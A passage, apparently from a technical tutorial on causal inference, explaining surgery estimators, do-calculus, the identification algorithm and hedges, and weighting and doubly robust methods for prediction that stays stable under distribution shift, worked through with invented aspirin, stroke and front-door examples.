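The converse is false, so surgery succeeds on strictly more problems than choosing a subset of features does. The paper's main text supports this with the aspirin graph, which is a weak example because the empty set still works there. The stroke example is better, because even the empty set fails. With M as the drug and Z as blood pressure, the identified formula is

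P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σ_m P(m) · P(T | Z, m)

This can be stable even though neither factor is, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the patients are frail, and among patients with high blood pressure, 40% of the frail and 10% of the others have a stroke. The source hospital gives the drug to 20% of frail patients and 80% of the others. Among its patients with high blood pressure, the stroke rate is 16% with the drug and 34% without it. Half of all patients get the drug, so the formula gives 0.5 · 0.16 + 0.5 · 0.34 = 0.25.

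A second hospital gives the drug to 90% of frail patients and 50% of the others. The stroke rates become 29.3% and 15%, and 70% of patients get the drug. The formula gives 0.7 · 0.293 + 0.3 · 0.15, which is again 0.25. The changes cancel because the formula weights frail and other patients by their shares of all patients, which prescribing does not affect.

Surgery can also make more features usable when a stable conditional does exist. Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure*, give the example of predicting the severity of pneumonia when hospital equipment is mutable. The distribution of severity conditional on asthma, the X-ray and the equipment is stable, but also conditioning on admission to intensive care makes it unstable. If the analyst sets the equipment instead of observing it, the predictor can use all four features.

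### A gap between the printed algorithm and its proofs

Lee and colleagues also noticed that the original paper's proofs describe a search over every set of variables that contains M, but the printed algorithm does not explicitly perform one. The algorithm sets M, sometimes the label, and any variables that the exchange rule moves.

The difference matters in some graphs. Suppose a drug M lowers blood pressure B, high blood pressure damages the arteries (D), and damaged arteries cause strokes T. Only the prescribing of the drug is mutable. One hidden confounder affects the drug and blood pressure, and another affects blood pressure and strokes:

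S → M → B → D → T, with M ↔ B and B ↔ T

The printed algorithm finds no estimator here because every query it forms depends on the drug's effect on blood pressure, which the data can't separate from the first confounder's effect. Setting D would remove this dependence, but the exchange rule doesn't allow it when D is the only observed feature, because D ← B ↔ T is an active back-door path. Adding B to the observed features blocks that path, so D can be set, but the query then includes the distribution of B under do(M), which is not identifiable.

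Setting both M and D from the start avoids the problem:

P(T | do(M, D)) = Σ_b P(b) · P(T | D, b)

This predictor is stable and uses only quantities in the source data, so the completeness theorem does not hold for the algorithm as printed. The other results still hold, because every predictor the algorithm returns intervenes on at least the variables in M, and the proof that covers stable conditionals does not require a larger set.

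Searching the larger sets too fixes the problem but makes the procedure much slower. In the printed version, each feature outside M is either in Z or left out, so 20 such features give about a million subsets. In the full version, the analyst can observe each feature, set it or leave it out, which gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Lee and colleagues developed a faster search that avoids listing every combination.

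## Deciding whether the interventional distribution can be computed from the data

The surgery procedure can only use an interventional distribution that is identifiable. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines a quantity as identifiable if any two models that fit the assumed graph and give the recorded variables the same distribution also give that quantity the same value. If two such models give it different values, no amount of source data can show which value is correct.

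The simplest failure involves only two recorded variables. Suppose the records show which patients got a drug (M) and which had a stroke (T), but neither frailty nor blood pressure:

S → M → T, with M ↔ T

Suppose half of the patients get the drug, and 14% of them have a stroke, compared with 46% of the others. One explanation is that the drug does nothing. Half of all patients are frail, strokes happen to 50% of frail patients and 10% of the rest, and doctors give the drug to 10% of frail patients and 90% of the rest. Another explanation is that frailty has no effect on strokes and the drug cuts the risk from 46% to 14%. Both explanations fit the causal graph, because an arrow permits an effect but does not require one, and both produce the same records. But the stroke rate if every patient got the drug, P(T=1 | do(M=1)), is 30% under the first explanation and 14% under the second.

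### The three rules of do-calculus

An analyst can show that a quantity is identifiable by rewriting it until no do(·) is left. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for doing this. To check whether a rule applies, the analyst deletes some arrows from the graph and tests for d-separation. Below, x stands for the variables already set, w for the variables observed, and z for the variables the rule acts on.

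Rule 1 drops an observation that gives no further information about T:

P(T | z, w, do(x)) = P(T | w, do(x))

The first rule of do-calculus lets the analyst drop an observation z from P(T | z, w, do(x)) if z and T are d-separated given w and x after the arrows into x are deleted. A surgery estimator is stable because this rule lets the analyst drop S. In the aspirin graph, for example, P(T | C, do(A), S) = P(T | C, do(A)).

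Rule 2 is the exchange of observation and intervention that the surgery procedure uses:

P(T | w, do(x, z)) = P(T | z, w, do(x))

Here the analyst deletes the arrows into x and out of z. The rule works for any outcome, not just the label. For example, aspirin's only back-door path to chest pain runs through cancer (A ↔ T → C). Once cancer status is known, observing aspirin use and setting it give the same distribution of chest pain, so P(C | T, do(A)) = P(C | T, A).

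Rule 3 drops an intervention that has no effect:

P(T | w, do(x, z)) = P(T | w, do(x))

The analyst deletes the arrows into x and z, then tests whether z and T are d-separated given w and x. Aspirin (A) doesn't affect cancer (T), so P(T | do(A)) = P(T).

As an exception, Rule 3 leaves in place the arrows into any member of z that directly or indirectly causes an observed variable in w. Suppose aspirin sometimes upsets the stomach and nothing else does. In ordinary records, an upset stomach is evidence that the patient takes aspirin, and therefore of smoking and cancer. If someone sets aspirin use from outside, an upset stomach is no longer evidence of smoking. Dropping do(A) would therefore change the answer, so the test should fail, and keeping the arrows into A makes it fail.

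Together, rules 2 and 3 give the formula behind the aspirin surgery estimator, P(T, C | do(A)) = P(T) · P(C | T, A).

Pearl published the rules in 1995. In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl and, separately, Huang and Valtorta proved that they are complete, meaning that if no sequence of the rules removes every do(·), the quantity is not identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to conditional queries such as P(T | C, do(A)). *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) developed a version of the calculus for data distorted by selection and for graphs that are only partly known. It stresses that the rules are valid only under positivity conditions, which roughly require the relevant combinations of values to have a non-zero probability.

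Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that this notation is unnecessary because ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough. They write one joint distribution over two copies of the variables, one for the world that produced the data and one for the world after the intervention, and specify which mechanisms the copies share. In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin. Replacing only the mechanism for the dose, and keeping everything else the same in both copies, gives the same answer as do(·). They don't claim that the causal toolbox is useless, only that it is unnecessary. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) had already derived the three rules from ordinary conditional independence. It adds a variable for each possible intervention that indicates whether someone sets the value or leaves it alone, much as an S node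 indicates the environment.

Changing the notation doesn't make more quantities identifiable. A Bayesian model of the drug and stroke data could assign some probability to each of the two explanations, but their relative probability would depend on the prior, no matter how many patients were in the records.

### The identification algorithm

The three rules of do-calculus don't include a procedure for choosing which one to apply next. Jin Tian and Pearl developed an algorithm that decides mechanically whether the interventional distribution can be computed from the data, and Shpitser and Pearl simplified it and proved it complete. The algorithm runs on the graph redrawn without hidden variables.

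The algorithm divides this graph into confounded components. Two variables are in the same component if a path made entirely of two-headed arrows connects them. A variable without any two-headed arrows is a component by itself. In the version of the stroke example that records blood pressure (Z), the graph is

S → M → Z → T, with M ↔ T

and its components are {M, T} and {Z}.

Each component C has a factor, Q[C], which is the distribution of its members when every other recorded variable is set from outside. The source data always determine these factors. To compute one, the analyst lists the variables with causes before effects, takes the probability of each member of C given all the variables before it, and multiplies these probabilities. For the stroke graph this gives

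Q[Z] = P(Z | M) and Q[M, T] = P(M) · P(T | M, Z)

The product of the two factors is the joint distribution of M, Z and T.

A query usually needs the factor of a smaller set. To find P(Y | do(X)), the version of the algorithm that Subbaswamy and colleagues use takes these steps:

1. Delete X from the graph and keep only Y and its remaining direct and indirect causes. Call this set D.
2. Split D into its confounded components.
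3. For each component, start again from the full set of recorded variables and remove the unwanted ones one at a time. The algorithm can remove a variable B if none of B's children is in the same confounded component as B. It works out the components again after each removal.
4. If this isolates every component of D, multiply their factors and sum over the variables in D that are not in Y. If the algorithm gets stuck on any component, report failure.

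Removing B also changes the distribution. If V is the current set and C is the component that contains B, then

Q[V without B] = (Q[V] / Q[C]) · Σ_B Q[C]

The order of removal doesn't affect whether the algorithm succeeds. Shpitser (2023) explains in *When does the ID algorithm fail?* that each removal only deletes edges, which can never make another variable harder to remove. The algorithm therefore never has to try a different order, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

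### The front-door graph

The stroke graph with blood pressure is the front-door graph. No ordinary conditional distribution is stable in it, so the analyst wants P(T | Z, do(M)). Once the drug is set, blood pressure has no back-door path to stroke, so the query equals P(T | do(M, Z)) by rule 2. The algorithm then has to isolate {T}.

It can remove Z, because Z's only child, T, is in a different component. This leaves Q[M, T] = P(M) · P(T | M, Z). Now M has no children left, so the algorithm can remove it too, by summing over its values. The result is the formula given earlier for this graph:

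P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σ_m P(m) · P(T | m, Z)

The do-calculus leads to the same formula:

P(T | Z, do(M)) = P(T | do(M, Z)), by rule 2

= P(T | do(Z)), by rule 3, because the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure

= Σ_m P(T | m, do(Z)) · P(m | do(Z)), by ordinary probability

= Σ_m P(T | m, Z) · P(m)

The last line uses rule 2 on the factor for strokes, because the only back-door path from Z to T passes through M, which is now observed. It uses rule 3 on the factor for the drug, which blood pressure does not affect.

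Some invented numbers show the difference from ordinary conditioning. Half of the patients at each hospital are frail (U=1). At the source hospital, 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others go without the drug. At the deployment hospital these figures are reversed. Blood pressure is high (Z=1) in 80% of patients without the drug and 20% of patients with it. The risk of a stroke is

P(T=1) = 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.4U

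At the source hospital, 90% of the patients without the drug are frail. Those with high blood pressure therefore have a stroke risk of 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.86. For patients with high blood pressure who take the drug, the risk is 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.54. Half of all patients go without the drug, so the front-door formula gives

0.5 · 0.86 + 0.5 · 0.54 = 0.70

The ordinary conditional P(T=1 | Z=1) uses different weights. Among patients with high blood pressure, 80% are not on the drug, so the conditional is 0.8 · 0.86 + 0.2 · 0.54 = 0.796. At the deployment hospital the two risks are swapped, which leaves the front-door average at 0.70 but lowers the ordinary conditional to 0.604.

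| Risk of stroke | Source | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, no drug | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| High blood pressure, drug | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| High blood pressure, ordinary conditional | 0.796 | 0.604 |
| High blood pressure, front-door formula | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Normal blood pressure, ordinary conditional | 0.204 | 0.396 |
| Normal blood pressure, front-door formula | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The front-door predictor doesn't take the patient's own drug use as an input. The analyst needs drug records to fit the formula, but the deployment hospital only needs to measure blood pressure.

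Causal graphs in practice are rarely as small as the front-door graph. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) gives a graphical test for whether a larger graph can be reduced to it.

### The hedge

The algorithm fails on the graph that omits blood pressure, S → M → T with M ↔ T. It needs to isolate {T}, but it can't remove M because M's child T is in the same confounded component as M. The front-door graph has the same hidden confounder, but the algorithm succeeds there because the drug acts through a recorded variable that does not share that confounder.

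When the algorithm fails, the set it was trying to isolate and the larger set on which it got stuck form a structure called a hedge. A hedge for P(Y | do(X)) is a pair of sets, one inside the other, with these properties:

- In each set, two-headed arrows connect all the members.
- The two sets have the same end points, and every member of a set is either an end point or has a directed path to one inside that set. The end points belong to Y or affect it along paths that avoid X.
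- The larger set contains at least one variable from X, and the smaller set contains none.

In the failed example, the larger set is {M, T}, the smaller is {T}, and the end point is T.

Shpitser and Pearl showed that a hedge makes identification impossible by constructing two models that produce the same data but differ under intervention. In both, every hidden variable is a fair coin. In the first model, each observed variable is 1 if an odd number of its causes are 1, and 0 otherwise. The second is the same except that members of the smaller set do not depend on any causes outside it. For the drug and stroke graph, both models make M a copy of the hidden coin. In the first, T depends on M and the coin, which always match, so T is always 0. In the second, T depends on neither and is also always 0, so the data are identical. But if someone sets M to 1, T becomes 1 half the time in the first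 model and stays at 0 in the second.

A corollary published in 2006 as part of the original theory wrongly stated that P(Y | do(X)) is identifiable only if there is also no hedge for any query that sets just some of the variables in X. Shpitser gives a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable but the effect of setting one of them alone is not. The algorithm is correct, and a hedge for the exact query still rules out identification. In the earlier example in which high blood pressure damages the arteries (D), there is also a hedge for P(T | do(M)) but not for P(T | do(M, D)). When using surgery, an analyst whose query is not identifiable should therefore try setting more variables before giving up.

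The R package causaleffect, described in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018), implements the algorithm for both unconditional and conditional queries. When the algorithm fails, the hedge shows which hidden confounders are responsible. In Python, Ananke, DoWhy and y0 include versions of the algorithm.

### A faster search for a surgery estimator

The faster search by Lee and colleagues, called ID4IP, uses the graph to construct identifiable queries directly.

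The hedge criterion also applies to conditional queries. First, use rule 2 of do-calculus to replace conditioning on a feature with intervening on it, for as many features as the rule allows. The query is then identifiable exactly when there is no hedge for the joint interventional distribution of T and the features still conditioned on.

ID4IP starts with a quick test of whether any surgery estimator exists. It finds the largest set containing T in which two-headed arrows connect all the members and every member has a directed path to T inside the set. If S points at any variable in this set, no surgery estimator exists. In the drug and stroke graph without blood pressure, the set is {M, T}, and S points at M, so the search stops. In the front-door graph, the set is {T}, because M's only directed path to T runs through Z, which no two-headed arrow connects to the others. S doesn't point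 at T, so the search continues.

The search then intervenes on the variables outside the set that point into it, and treats the set's other members as observed features. In the front-door graph, this gives P(T | do(Z)), which equals the front-door formula. The search also tries to add T's children and the variables that share a hidden confounder with T, along with the confounded sets that lead to them. It excludes any extension that S points into. In the aspirin graph, adding chest pain requires intervening on its other cause, aspirin, which gives P(T | C, do(A)).

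ID4IP chooses among the candidates by adding observed features one by one, each time taking the feature that reduces the loss most. The number of queries it considers grows only polynomially. Lee and colleagues proved that it returns at least one surgery estimator whenever one exists, but not that it returns the best one.

They compared it with an exhaustive search on random graphs. With 32 recorded variables, the exhaustive search found no estimator in the first 100 seconds. They also used two established networks, with a limit of 120 seconds. The Sachs data contain measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, and the task was to predict one of them, Akt. Alarm is a 37-variable model of patient monitoring, which they modified to have 28 recorded variables and seven hidden confounders, and the task was to predict blood pressure. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which for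 tasks like these is the share of correct predictions:

| Method | Sachs | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ID4IP | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The exhaustive search did worse on Alarm because the time limit stopped it before it reached the better estimators. On the smaller Sachs graph, the two searches did equally well. The comparison with logistic regression is less informative because that model used only three features on Sachs and five on Alarm.

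When ID4IP reports that no surgery estimator exists, it rules out fewer predictors than the 2019 procedure does, because Lee and colleagues only count predictors of the form P(T | W, do(X)), which never set the label T. Their search therefore always fails if S points at T. It also fails on the earlier graph M → T → Y with M ↔ T if S points at M, although the 2019 procedure succeeds there by setting the label.

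### What to do when identification fails

If the label has a recorded effect, the cheapest remedy is to set the label as well, because it needs no new data.

Another option is to record the confounder, here frailty (U). This can help even if only the source hospital does it, because the analyst can then compute

P(T | do(M)) = Σ_u P(u) · P(T | M, u)

and the deployment hospital doesn't need to know who is frail. This assumes that frailty is equally common at both. Alternatively, the source hospital could record an intermediate variable such as blood pressure, which turns the problem into the front-door case.

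Two proxies for an unrecorded confounder are sometimes enough to compute the interventional distribution, but conditioning on a single rough proxy is not. Proximal causal inference methods use one proxy that may be related to the treatment but must not affect the outcome, and another that may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by the treatment. The proxies must also vary enough with the confounder to reveal its influence, which is hard to check without data on the confounder.

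Experiments avoid the problem by breaking the link between the confounder and the treatment. A trial that randomly assigns the drug measures P(T | do(M)) directly. If the trial's patients differ in age from those at the deployment hospital, Pearl shows that the analyst can sometimes correct for this by weighting the results for each age group by its share of the new population, which requires knowing the new patients' ages.

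Adding experimental records to the training data may not be enough to make a predictor accurate under intervention. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) simulated data in which one variable, A, causes another, B, and both determine the measurements that a neural network receives. They trained the network on 39,600 ordinary examples and 400 in which they had set B at random. It predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but only 58.56% on experimental data, because it had learned to use B as a clue to A. Giving both kinds of example equal weight raised the experimental accuracy to 68.65% and lowered the ordinary accuracy to 93.24%. Their proposed method also penalises statistical dependence between the network's internal representations of A and B in the experimental examples, where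 A and B themselves are independent. This improved accuracy under intervention in tests on simulated data, face images and text.

### Settling for bounds

If none of these is possible, the data may still limit the answer to a range. In the drug and stroke example, half of the patients got the drug and 14% of them had a stroke, which is 7% of all patients. If the other half had also taken it, anywhere from none to all of them could have had a stroke, so P(T=1 | do(M=1)) is between 7% and 57%. This range includes both the 14% and the 30% from the competing explanations and is too wide for most clinical purposes.

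Data from several environments can narrow the range. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm for computing bounds from several source environments, including experimental ones. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) splits a query into the factors of its confounded components, takes each factor from an environment where it can be computed, and bounds only the rest.

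An analyst can also bound a predictor's error by searching for the environment where it does worst, among all those consistent with the selection diagram and the source data (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*). With one binary feature and a binary label, each individual must follow one of four patterns: the label is always 0, always 1, the same as the feature, or the opposite. The only unknown is the joint distribution of the feature and these patterns, so the search is a linear program and can be solved exactly.

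In one test, a feature both caused the label and shared a hidden confounder with it. One source environment had the same label mechanism as deployment, and the other had the same feature mechanism. A simple classifier had an error of about 10% in one source environment and 6% in the other. The deployment distribution was not identifiable, but the classifier's error there could be at most 18%, which is a useful guarantee.

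For larger problems they use neural networks to represent the unknown mechanisms. They also train predictors this way, by repeatedly finding the worst environment for the current predictor, generating data from it, and retraining on all the environments found so far. One test was to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least five, when the digit's colour was a misleading clue whose link to the label could change. An ordinary classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, and theirs had about 25%, the best possible. However, only their method had access to the selection diagram.

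Unlike the linear program, the neural version gives a valid bound only if its search finds the worst environment. If the optimisation stops early, the reported worst case will be too optimistic.

A few labelled cases from the deployment environment can also help. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) builds candidate predictors from mechanisms learned in the source environment and uses the new cases to choose among them. In one example, the label is a noisy difference between two features, but the deployment environment uses a different pair of features from the source. No conditional distribution is stable, but the analyst can learn the subtraction from the source data and then only has to find out which features to subtract. The paper's main results assume no hidden confounders, so they do not cover graphs that contain a hedge.

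## Fitting an interventional predictor

Identification gives a formula made of probabilities in the source data. To turn the formula into a trained model, an analyst can model each probability separately and combine the results, or reweight the training data and fit a single model.

### Modelling each factor

In the aspirin formula, P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A), the first factor is just the proportion of patients with cancer, so the analyst only has to train a model that predicts chest pain from cancer and aspirin use.

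Formulas that sum over a variable may need simulation. In 2019, Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals from temperature, humidity, wind speed and "feels-like" temperature. They treated the first three as mutable because weather differs between seasons. Their formula averages the expected number of rentals over temperature:

Σ_temp E[rentals | temp, humidity, wind, feels-like] · P(temp | humidity, wind)

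They fitted a linear model with normally distributed noise to each term and computed the average from 10,000 random draws. With linear models they could have computed it exactly, but simulation also works with any model that can generate temperatures.

This approach often requires the distribution of features given the label, which is easy to model for a yes-or-no symptom and hard for an X-ray. Front-door formulas have a similar problem when the intermediate variable has many dimensions, as *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) points out. Sejdinovic (2024), in *An Overview of Causal Inference Using Kernel Embeddings*, describes estimators that avoid estimating densities by representing each factor as a regression and chaining the regressions.

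### Reweighting the training data

Weighting avoids modelling the features altogether. Each source patient with label t and aspirin use a gets the weight

w(t, a) = P(t) · P(a) / P(t, a)

At the source hospital, 40% of patients have cancer and half take aspirin, so the weights are:

| Patient | Share of source data | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, aspirin | 0.32 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
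| No cancer, aspirin | 0.18 | 1.667 | 0.30 |
| Cancer, no aspirin | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| No cancer, no aspirin | 0.42 | 0.714 | 0.30 |

In the weighted data, 40% of aspirin users and 40% of non-users have cancer, as if a coin toss had decided who takes aspirin. The analyst then trains any sufficiently flexible model to predict T from A and C, counting each patient in proportion to their weight.

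The proof that this gives the surgery predictor is short. The source distribution is P(t, a, c) = P(t, a) · P(c | t, a). Multiplying by the weight gives

P_w(t, a, c) = P(t) · P(a) · P(c | t, a)

Conditioning on a and c cancels P(a), so

P_w(t | a, c) = P(t) · P(c | t, a) / Σ_t' P(t') · P(c | t', a) = P(t | c, do(a))

For example, suppose that among 1,000 source patients, 128 with cancer and 9 without it have chest pain and take aspirin. Weighting changes these counts to 80 and 15, so the weighted share with cancer is 80/95, or 0.842, which matches the earlier surgery estimate.

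The records don't include smoking (K), so the analyst can't estimate the real prescribing mechanism, P(A | K). The weight P(t) · P(a) / P(t, a) equals P(a) / P(a | t), so it uses P(A | T) instead. P(A | T) is enough because smoking drops out of the surgery formula.

Computing a patient's weight requires knowing whether the patient has cancer, so weighting only works with labelled training data. A new patient doesn't need a weight because the trained model takes aspirin use and chest pain as inputs and returns a risk.

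Adding chest pain to the weight model is an easy mistake to make. The weight is then P(a) / P(a | t, c), and the weighted distribution becomes P(t, c) · P(a), which removes aspirin's effect on pain. As a result, the model predicts a risk of 0.674 for every patient with pain, whether or not they take aspirin.

The order of the variables can also affect the weights. In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues published a general method for graphs with hidden confounders. It lists causes before effects and builds the weight from the probability of the mutable variable given certain earlier variables. The aspirin graph allows either order because neither cancer nor aspirin causes the other. But the method gives P(A | T) only if cancer is listed first. If aspirin is listed first, it gives P(A), and the resulting weights don't remove the link between aspirin and cancer.

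### An environment where the predictor is an ordinary conditional

Subbaswamy and colleagues also proved that, for a single mutable variable, the surgery predictor equals the ordinary conditional distribution in an environment where that variable is uniformly distributed and independent of its causes. If the variable is whether a patient receives aspirin, this environment would be a hospital that gives aspirin to a random half of its patients.

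The proof compares two versions of the factorization. Intervening on aspirin deletes the factor P(A | K), while moving to the random hospital replaces it with the constant 1/2, which cancels when the analyst normalises over T. The same argument works for a continuous variable confined to a bounded interval.

Sejdinovic notes that the mutable variable can have any distribution in the hypothetical environment, not only a uniform one, as long as it no longer depends on its causes. The distribution must also give every relevant value a positive probability. The analyst can therefore drop P(a) from the weight and use 1 / P(a | t). Subbaswamy and colleagues did this for a sepsis model, also conditioning on age and gender.

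Keeping P(a) usually gives less extreme weights. If only 5% of patients took aspirin, the weights 1 / P(a | t) would make them half of the weighted data, while the weights P(a) / P(a | t) would leave them at 5%. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) similarly stabilises front-door weights by replacing the inverse of a probability with a ratio of two probabilities.

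### When the source data lack some combinations

Weighting requires overlap, meaning that the source data contain enough patients with each combination of label and mutable variable. Suppose 99.9% of cancer patients took aspirin, compared with half of the other patients. In a sample of 10,000, about four patients would have cancer and not take aspirin, and each would have a weight of about 300. Those four patients would be the model's only data on how often cancer causes pain without aspirin.

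Modelling each factor doesn't solve this, because the analyst still has to estimate P(C | T, A) for the same four people. A simple parametric model may give a precise-looking answer, but only by extrapolating from other patients. If a combination never occurs, the analyst can't estimate the missing probability from the data alone.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

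which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. In the original aspirin example, 1,000 patients have an effective sample size of about 747. In the example with poor overlap, 10,000 patients have one of only about 270. A single number can hide a sparse group, so the analyst should also count the patients in each combination and look at the largest weights. The average weight should be close to 1, and aspirin users and non-users should have about the same cancer rate in the weighted data.

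Trimming large weights, which here means capping them at a maximum, makes the estimates less variable but gives up stability. With a cap of 2 in the original example, only the weight of 2.5 changes. The estimated risk for a patient with pain who doesn't take aspirin falls from 0.727 to 0.681, toward the ordinary model's 0.432. If the analyst trained on the deployment hospital's data instead, the same cap would leave that estimate at 0.727 and lower the estimate for aspirin users with pain from 0.842 to 0.810. The predictor therefore depends again on the prescribing habits of the hospital that supplied the data.

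*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) reduces variance by giving less weight to patients whose probability of treatment is extreme. This changes the mix of patient characteristics in the weighted data, which matters less when the model conditions on those characteristics. In the aspirin example, the weights depend on the label, so the same step would change the cancer rate that the predictor assumes.

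The analyst can also predict only where there is overlap. For example, if too few cancer patients go without aspirin, the analyst can restrict the predictor to aspirin users. The predictor remains stable for them because it uses non-users only to estimate the overall cancer rate.

It is better, if possible, to add data from a hospital that prescribes differently. With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals in the example, every weight would be exactly 1, because the hospitals' opposite prescribing habits cancel out. An ordinary model fitted to the pooled data would then be the surgery predictor.

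### Weights for any identified formula

Weights also exist for more complicated formulas. Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2020) proved in *Learning Causal Effects via Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* that every identifiable interventional distribution can be written as an ordinary conditional distribution in suitably weighted data. Their algorithm follows the same steps as the identification algorithm but returns a weight and a set of variables to condition on. For P(T, C | do(A)), it returns the aspirin weight derived above.

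In the front-door graph, where a drug M affects strokes T only through blood pressure Z, the analyst weights each training example by P(z) / P(z | m) and trains a model to predict strokes from blood pressure alone. This weight doesn't involve the label, and it randomises blood pressure rather than the mutable drug.

In the earlier numerical example, patients with high blood pressure get a weight of 0.625 if they don't take the drug and 2.5 if they do. The two groups then have the same total weight, so the model's stroke risk for high blood pressure is 0.70, the same as the front-door formula gives.

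Jung and colleagues also addressed large weights. They used an error bound with two terms. The first grows with the average difference between the exact weights and the weights used, and the second grows with the mean square of the weights used. Smoother weights increase the first term and reduce the second. Their method therefore learns an approximation to the exact weights and penalizes large values, with a penalty that shrinks as the sample grows.

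They tested weighting in simulations of three graphs with 15 binary background variables and up to 1,000 samples. In two graphs, weighting was more accurate than modelling each factor, and in the third it was about as accurate. Smoothing the weights clearly helped in one graph. Weighting also scaled well with the number of background variables, while the running time of modelling each factor rose steeply because that method had to sum over combinations of those variables.

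*Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects* (2026) applies weighted training to treatments that are pieces of text, using a fine-tuned language model to predict their outcomes. It studies the error from limited data only empirically, because the training procedure is too complex for formal analysis.

### Doubly robust estimators

Weighting can give the wrong answer if the model for the weights is wrong, and modelling each factor can do so if any of the factor models is wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches so that only one set of models has to be correct.

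In the stroke example, let g(m) be the modelled stroke risk for patients with high blood pressure and drug status m. The doubly robust estimate of P(T=1 | do(Z=1)) is the average, over all source patients, of

g(m) + [z = 1] / P(z = 1 | m) · (t − g(m))

where [z = 1] is 1 for patients with high blood pressure and 0 for the rest. Suppose g is badly wrong and gives everyone a risk of 0.5. The true risks are 0.86 without the drug and 0.54 with it, so the second term averages 0.5 · 0.36 + 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.20. Adding this to 0.5 gives the correct answer, 0.70. If g is right but the model for blood pressure is wrong, the second term averages zero and the answer is again 0.70.

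*Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (Bhattacharya, Nabi and Shpitser, 2020) derived doubly robust estimators for a large class of graphs that includes the front-door graph. *Estimating Identifiable Causal Effects through Double Machine Learning* (Jung, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) extended the approach to every identifiable effect. Its method fits the component models on half of the data, evaluates the estimate on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results, which prevents overfitting in the models from biasing the estimate.

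The method also works when the component models learn slowly. If their errors shrink at least as fast as N^(−1/4), where N is the sample size, the error of the final estimate shrinks like N^(−1/2). A hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 3 at the first rate and 10 at the second.

These estimators were designed to estimate an intervention's effect on a population, but a predictor must give a risk for every combination of features. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) partly solves this problem for front-door graphs. It constructs a corrected outcome for each person. Among people with the same background features, the average corrected outcome equals the front-door quantity, so an analyst can estimate that quantity by regressing the corrected outcome on those features.

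Other work makes doubly robust estimation faster or reduces the causal knowledge it requires. *Unified covariate adjustment for causal inference* develops scalable estimators for a broad class of formulas made of sums and products. *Estimating Identifiable Causal Effects on Markov Equivalence Class through Double Machine Learning* (2021) covers cases where the data narrow the causal graph to a set of candidates but don't determine which is correct.

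### Training with an independent label and nuisance

Research on image classifiers led to the same weights as in the aspirin example. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider nuisances, which are variables whose relationship with the label changes between environments. The background of a photograph is an example. Cows usually appear on grass and penguins on snow, but a classifier should also recognise a cow on snow.

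They assume that the label's overall distribution and the distribution of the features given the label and nuisance are the same everywhere. In the aspirin example, these are P(T) and P(C | T, A). They then train on a distribution in which the label and nuisance are independent. They weight each example by P(t) / P(t | a), which equals P(t) · P(a) / P(t, a), so they train on the same distribution as the weighted surgery predictor. They also propose generating new data by drawing the label and nuisance independently and using a generative model to produce the features.

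Puli and colleagues proved that, in any environment their assumptions allow, a predictor trained this way never has a higher expected log loss than predicting from the label's overall distribution. The proof requires that, in the randomised data, the nuisance adds no information about the label once the predictor's inputs are known. This holds whenever the nuisance is itself an input, so the guarantee applies to the surgery predictor in the aspirin example. At the deployment hospital, that predictor's log loss is 0.52, compared with 0.67 for always predicting 0.4.

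The methods differ when the nuisance is not an input. If the analyst leaves aspirin out of the model, the weighted data give a risk of 0.762 for patients with chest pain. That number depends on how many source patients take aspirin, and would be 0.819 if 90% did. The condition for the guarantee also fails, because aspirin use still helps interpret the pain.

In such cases, Puli and colleagues look for a summary of the features that does meet the condition. In one of their examples, one feature is the label minus the nuisance and another is the label plus the nuisance, both with added noise. Adding the two features cancels the nuisance and leaves a usable signal. If chest pain is the only feature, no informative summary meets the condition, so their method can do no better than predict the overall cancer rate of 0.4. The surgery predictor can do better because it also uses whether each patient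 takes aspirin.

A predictor that doesn't need the nuisance at deployment is useful for images, where the nuisance may be hard to record. In an experiment on detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, Puli and colleagues used the parts of the image outside the lungs as the nuisance, so they didn't need to list every difference between hospitals' equipment.

Making the label and nuisance independent is the wrong goal if the nuisance affects the label. In the stroke example, the drug prevents strokes, so drug use and strokes would remain dependent even if doctors prescribed the drug at random. Weights that made them independent would also fix the overall stroke rate at the source hospital's value, although that rate changes with prescribing. Graph surgery makes the drug independent of its causes but keeps its effect on strokes.

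## Removing shift-prone influence from features by counterfactual normalization

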